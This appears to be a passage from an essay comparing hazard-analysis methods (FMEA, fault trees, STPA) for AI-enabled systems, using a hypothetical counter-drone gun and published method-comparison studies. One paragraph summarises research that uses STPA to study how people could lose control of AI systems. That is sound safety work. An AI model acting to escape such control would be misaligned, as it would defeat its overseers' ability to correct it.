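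Perfect agreement scores 1 and agreement no better than chance scores 0, so these analysts agreed much less than "80 percent" suggests. Pittaras and McGregor propose minimum levels of agreement for later versions of their labels. None of the studies discussed here establishes how well independent analysts agree on the causes of accidents, so anyone comparing accidents by cause should first ask for the agreement score.

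### Accidents in which every part works

Engineers have long used two methods to look for hazards. In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), they ask how each part could fail and what would follow. In *fault tree analysis*, which Bell Labs developed in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, they start with an accident and work backward to the combinations of events that could cause it. Both methods date from before computers were common in engineered systems (Abdulkhaleq et al., 2015).

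Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and pioneer of system safety, thinks these methods focus on the wrong things. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her lessons to AI, starting with the claim that reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. For example, a gun with a dead camera is no danger to friendly aircraft if the failure stops it from firing, but a gun in perfect working order can still shoot one down. Leveson also objects to explaining an accident as a chain of events that leads back to a root cause, because such explanations tend to isolate technical faults and operator errors and leave out the wider conditions that made them likely.

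Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, agree with Leveson that failures in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions between parts that work correctly. They blame many of these failures on engineers who counted only the machine and its immediate surroundings as the system. But they concentrate on AI components, because these are still unreliable enough to be a significant source of failure themselves. This is a good reply to Leveson, and the survey drone supports it. The classifier mislabelled the drone, so a list of classifier faults was a reasonable place to start.

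A taxonomy can also include interactions, such as the disagreement between the two decision aids in Cruz and colleagues' airfield scenario. But a system with ten parts has 45 pairs of parts and 120 groups of three, and no engineer will read a list that covers them all.

### Random faults and systematic ones

Khlaaf also objects that engineers developed FMEA and fault trees for hardware that fails at random. Suppose the gun has two independent motors and can turn with only one. If each motor fails on one mission in 1,000, both will fail on about one mission in a million. A second copy of the classifier would add no such protection, because it would give the survey drone the same wrong label as the first. Software faults of this kind are systematic, meaning that they come from the design and engineers can remove them only by changing the design or how people make or use the software.

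FMEA often includes a score that can underrate deliberate attacks. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) analyzed a system that brakes a car automatically to avoid a collision. They rated each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and how hard it would be to detect, then multiplied the three ratings. An attacker impersonating a sensor scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, the lowest of the 21 failures, because the analyst considered such an attack very unlikely. That likelihood rating may be right for a family car, but not for a weapon that an enemy is trying to defeat.

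Khlaaf's objection is much stronger against the scores than against the method's basic questions. An engineer can ask how the classifier might fail, and what would happen next, without estimating a probability. A systematic fault also has a frequency in use, which for the survey drone is how often the survey team flies.

Khlaaf also sees a use for classification. The paper criticizes catalogs of AI harms that lack a procedure for finding those harms in a particular system, but it recommends building on the US military's system safety standard and proposes a new taxonomy of the conditions in which an AI system is designed to work. In self-driving cars, these conditions are called the operational design domain. For the gun, they might include daylight, visibility of at least two kilometers and a list of the friendly aircraft in the training pictures. Anyone at the base could then notice that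 the survey drone was not on the list, although these conditions would not amount to the full specification that Kroll and Berzins found missing.

### Safety beyond the model

According to Dobbe, nobody can make an AI system safe by working on the model alone, because safety also depends on users, organizations and rules. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot near Williston, Florida, did not brake for a truck crossing the highway, and the crash killed the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. US investigators concluded that the system could not identify the truck. They also found that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods and use Autopilot in ways that contradicted the maker's warnings.

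An analyst who recorded only "vision failure" would recommend better vision software. Dobbe suggests the alternative of restricting the system to situations where its vision errors cannot create a hazard, such as roads with no crossing traffic. For the gun, the equivalent is the standing order to use approval mode around friendly aircraft.

Some existing taxonomies extend beyond the model. CNA's questions cover training and command, and Blanchard and colleagues count the people near a weapon as part of the risk. But defining the system broadly can leave nobody responsible. If it includes the base, the neighboring village and the army's purchasing rules, the engineer who built the classifier can truthfully say that most of it is somebody else's job. Dobbe follows Leveson in stating each safety condition as a constraint, and wants to make whoever can enforce it responsible for doing so. For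 the survey drone, the constraint could be the rule about testing the classifier on every new aircraft, and the airfield's flight controller could be responsible for enforcing it.

### STPA on the counter-drone gun

Leveson's alternative to FMEA is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for hazards in how people and machines control a system. The analyst identifies losses, hazards, the control structure, unsafe control actions and causal scenarios, in that order. The example below applies STPA to the gun in approval mode, with the beacon lock in place. The engineers designed the lock to respond only to a beacon at the target's position, because otherwise any friendly aircraft near the base would disable the gun during an attack.

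*Losses* are the outcomes the analyst wants to prevent. Here they are death or injury, loss of a friendly aircraft, and damage to the base from an attack.

*Hazards*, in Leveson's sense, are states of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Unlike the everyday meaning, this excludes things designers cannot control, such as the weather. One hazard is that the gun fires while a friendly aircraft is in the path of its rounds. Another is that a hostile drone gets through without being shot at. The analyst turns each hazard into a constraint, such as "the gun must not fire while a friendly aircraft is in the path of its rounds".

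The *control structure* is a diagram of who or what gives commands, and what information comes back. The table shows a simple version.

| Controller | Commands | Information received |
|---|---|---|
| Base commander | Tells the crew which mode to use | Reports from the crew |
| Flight controller | Tells friendly pilots when and where to fly | Position reports from pilots |
| Operator | Approves or stops a shot | A close-up picture of the target, with its label |
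| Gun software | Aims and fires | Camera picture, distance to the target, state of the beacon lock |

The flight controller knows where the friendly aircraft are, but nothing in the diagram carries that information to the operator or the gun.

*Unsafe control actions* are commands that would create a hazard in some situation. STPA has four kinds, and the analyst checks each command against all of them. For the operator's approval and the shooting that follows, they might be:

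| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| A necessary command is missing | The operator does not approve a shot at an attacking drone |
| A command is unsafe to give | The operator approves a shot at a hostile drone while a helicopter is in the path of the rounds |
| A command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator approves a shot after the path has stopped being clear |
| An action stops too soon or goes on too long | The gun keeps firing after it has destroyed the drone |

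*Causal scenarios* explain how an unsafe command could come about. Take the helicopter. A hostile drone is 800 meters away, crossing in front of the gun at 40 meters per second. The rounds take one second to get there, so the gun aims 40 meters ahead of the drone while the camera stays on it. The line of fire and the line of sight get farther apart with distance. At 2,000 meters they are

40 × 2,000 / 800 = 100 meters

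apart. If the picture is 20 meters wide at the drone, it is only 50 meters wide at 2,000 meters, which is 25 meters on either side of the center. A helicopter in the line of fire at that distance is therefore well outside the picture. The operator sees a hostile drone against an empty sky and approves the shot, and a round that misses the drone hits the helicopter.

No part of the gun failed. The classifier labeled the drone correctly, the operator approved a real target, and the gun aimed as its designers intended. The lock allowed the shot because the target had no beacon. The helicopter was where the flight controller had sent it. Leveson argues that accidents often happen when a controller's picture of a process is wrong, and the operator's belief that the sky was empty is an example.

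The scenario leads to specific remedies. The software could compare the line of fire with the positions of all friendly beacons within range and block the shot if one is too close. The army could also buy rounds that destroy themselves shortly after passing the target. Testers could check the first remedy by removing the ammunition, flying a helicopter behind a target drone and seeing whether the trigger stays locked.

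An engineer using FMEA would examine the camera, the classifier, the lock and the motors, and could easily miss this hazard because each component works. Anyone who has trained on a rifle range knows to check what is behind a target, and an engineer with that rule on a checklist would find the hazard quickly. An analyst using STPA can find it without the rule, because the method requires asking when a correctly approved shot would be unsafe.

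### Commands instead of causes

STPA depends on a small taxonomy of its own, the four kinds of unsafe control action. Leveson and the makers of failure lists disagree partly about what to classify. Johnson classifies the causes of failures, while Leveson classifies the ways a command can be unsafe.

Classifying commands has an advantage over listing causes, because the four kinds are close to logically complete. Somebody either gives a command or does not, and a given command can be wrong for the situation, badly timed or of the wrong duration. No list of causes can be as complete, since engineers keep inventing components that fail in new ways.

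The analysis can still be incomplete, because an analyst has to think of the situations in which a command would be unsafe, and may never think of a helicopter. An STPA diagram can also leave out a person or machine, just as a checklist can lack an entry. The diagram above omits the survey team and whoever buys its drones, so an analyst relying on it could miss why the crew never heard about the new drone.

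Researchers who apply STPA to AI have also begun to add lists to it. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) use it to study how people might lose control of AI systems. They point out that such systems can be dangerous even when every component behaves as intended. Their main contribution is a set of prompts about AI that analysts use to find causal scenarios. The prompts cover each part of a control loop: the controller's decision rule, its model of the process, the process itself, the sensors, the devices that carry out commands, and delays. They demonstrate the method with the example of an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

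The demonstration covers only a simple control loop in operation. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully addressed systems with several AI agents or AI that improves itself, and that there is no evidence yet on whether the approach would work for AI with general human-level abilities. Their example shows how to use the prompts but does not test whether STPA finds more than a checklist would.

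Their approach suggests a way to combine Johnson's list with STPA. In the last step of STPA, an analyst studying the gun could use Johnson's root causes as prompts when asking why the operator might believe the sky is clear when it is not. Two possible answers are "erroneous operational data" and "overwhelming complexity". The analyst would then be looking for possible explanations of a dangerous command that had already been identified, which is much easier than guessing at accidents from the list alone.

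### What happened when researchers compared the methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, tested STPA, FMEA and fault trees with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. They randomly divided the students into three groups of seven, and each group applied each method to a different system: a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes, and the device that warns pilots of a possible collision. For each task, the students had two hours of training and then up to two hours to write software safety requirements. A requirement might be that the doors must stay closed while the train is moving.

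| Method | Average share of requirements found | Average share of types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70.0% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 63.3% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23.1% | 40.0% | 88 minutes |

Students using STPA found the most requirements and took the longest, and both differences were statistically significant. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that the older methods are more efficient because they took less time. But dividing the first column by the last gives about 0.38 percentage points per minute for STPA, 0.35 for FMEA and 0.26 for fault trees, so STPA was slightly more efficient by that measure. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use.

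The result is encouraging for STPA but less decisive than it looks, because the requirement counts come from only nine final group reports. Also, nobody knows how many requirements a perfect analysis would have found, so Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided each method's total by the number that all three methods had found together.

The three average shares add up to exactly 100 percent, probably because a requirement found by two methods counted twice. Otherwise, no two methods ever found the same requirement, which is hard to believe for something as simple as a train door. If requirements were counted twice, three identical reports would each have scored 33 percent, and the percentages show how much of the combined output came from each method, not how much of the danger it found. A group could also raise its score by splitting one requirement into three. The figures for types covered do not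 have this problem, and they show a much smaller lead for STPA over FMEA.

Sulaman and colleagues got a more even result with experienced analysts. One analyst had already applied STPA to the collision-avoidance system for an earlier study, and another then applied FMEA without seeing those results. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the two methods "deliver similar analysis results", though STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for communication errors between components.

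A diagram shows 13 hazards that both STPA and FMEA found and nine that only STPA found, while a detailed comparison lists 11 that only STPA found. The counts differ because two of STPA's broader hazards each match two of FMEA's, so the 13 shared hazards on FMEA's list correspond to only 11 on STPA's. Counting each broader hazard once, the two methods together found 30 distinct hazards. Both found 11 of them, STPA alone found another 11, and FMEA alone found eight.

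Because only one analyst used each method, the study cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. The analyst who used FMEA had 20 years of experience in industry, while the one who used STPA had about five years in research. Sulaman and colleagues warn that two analysts who start with the same information are highly likely to get different results. If two people using FMEA would also have agreed on only about a third of the hazards, who does the analysis may matter more than which method they use.

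Several case studies also favor STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe one in which Leveson and colleagues compared it with a standard aviation safety process for an aircraft's wheel brakes. STPA found hazards that the standard process had omitted, particularly those involving software, people and operations. Bloomfield and Rushby cite another in which researchers applied STPA to software that monitors drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found hazards in both that nobody had recognized. These findings are useful, but Leveson invented STPA, and a second analysis of any kind is likely to find something that the first one missed.

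Evidence from medicine also supports looking beyond components. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* cites a finding by US medical physicists that radiation therapy errors came more often from workflow and process than from equipment and software. If weapons are similar, a list of only classifier faults would miss most of the problems. But FMEA can also cover workflows. Hospital teams do this by mapping each step of a treatment and asking how it could go wrong, much as Cruz and colleagues did with an engagement.

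None of these studies tested a method on a weapon or counted how many accidents an analysis had prevented. A defense ministry could run a better experiment with the counter-drone gun. It would give several teams the same design documents and the same number of days, with half using STPA and half using FMEA with Johnson's list. Testers who had not seen the teams' work would then spend a month trying to make the unloaded gun fail, and the ministry could count how many of the resulting failures each team had predicted. With several teams per method, it could also see whether the method mattered more than the people using it.

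### Hazards that nobody has listed

A list of past failures covers only what has already gone wrong, and engineers cannot be sure that even a very long list is complete. A list of known enemy decoys, for example, would be out of date as soon as the enemy built a new kind.

Two independent lists can, however, give a rough idea of how much is missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. In Sulaman and colleagues' study, with matching hazards counted once, STPA found 22 and FMEA found 19. Of the 22 that STPA had found, FMEA also found 11, or half. If FMEA found half of all the hazards, including those that STPA missed, then the total would be about

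22 × 19 / 11 = 38.

The two analysts found 30 hazards between them, so about eight would remain undiscovered.

The true number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. Analysts tend to notice the same obvious hazards, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate lower. Some kinds of hazard may not appear on either list. Neither analyst found any hazards involving human error, although the car warns its driver before it brakes, and a driver can misunderstand a warning. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that this was because the system involved little human input.

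A program office could still use the estimate to decide when to stop hiring analysts. If a second analyst of the gun found mostly new hazards, a third would be worth paying for. If the second found almost nothing new, the office could instead spend the money on flying unfamiliar aircraft past the gun, which might reveal hazards that neither analyst had imagined.
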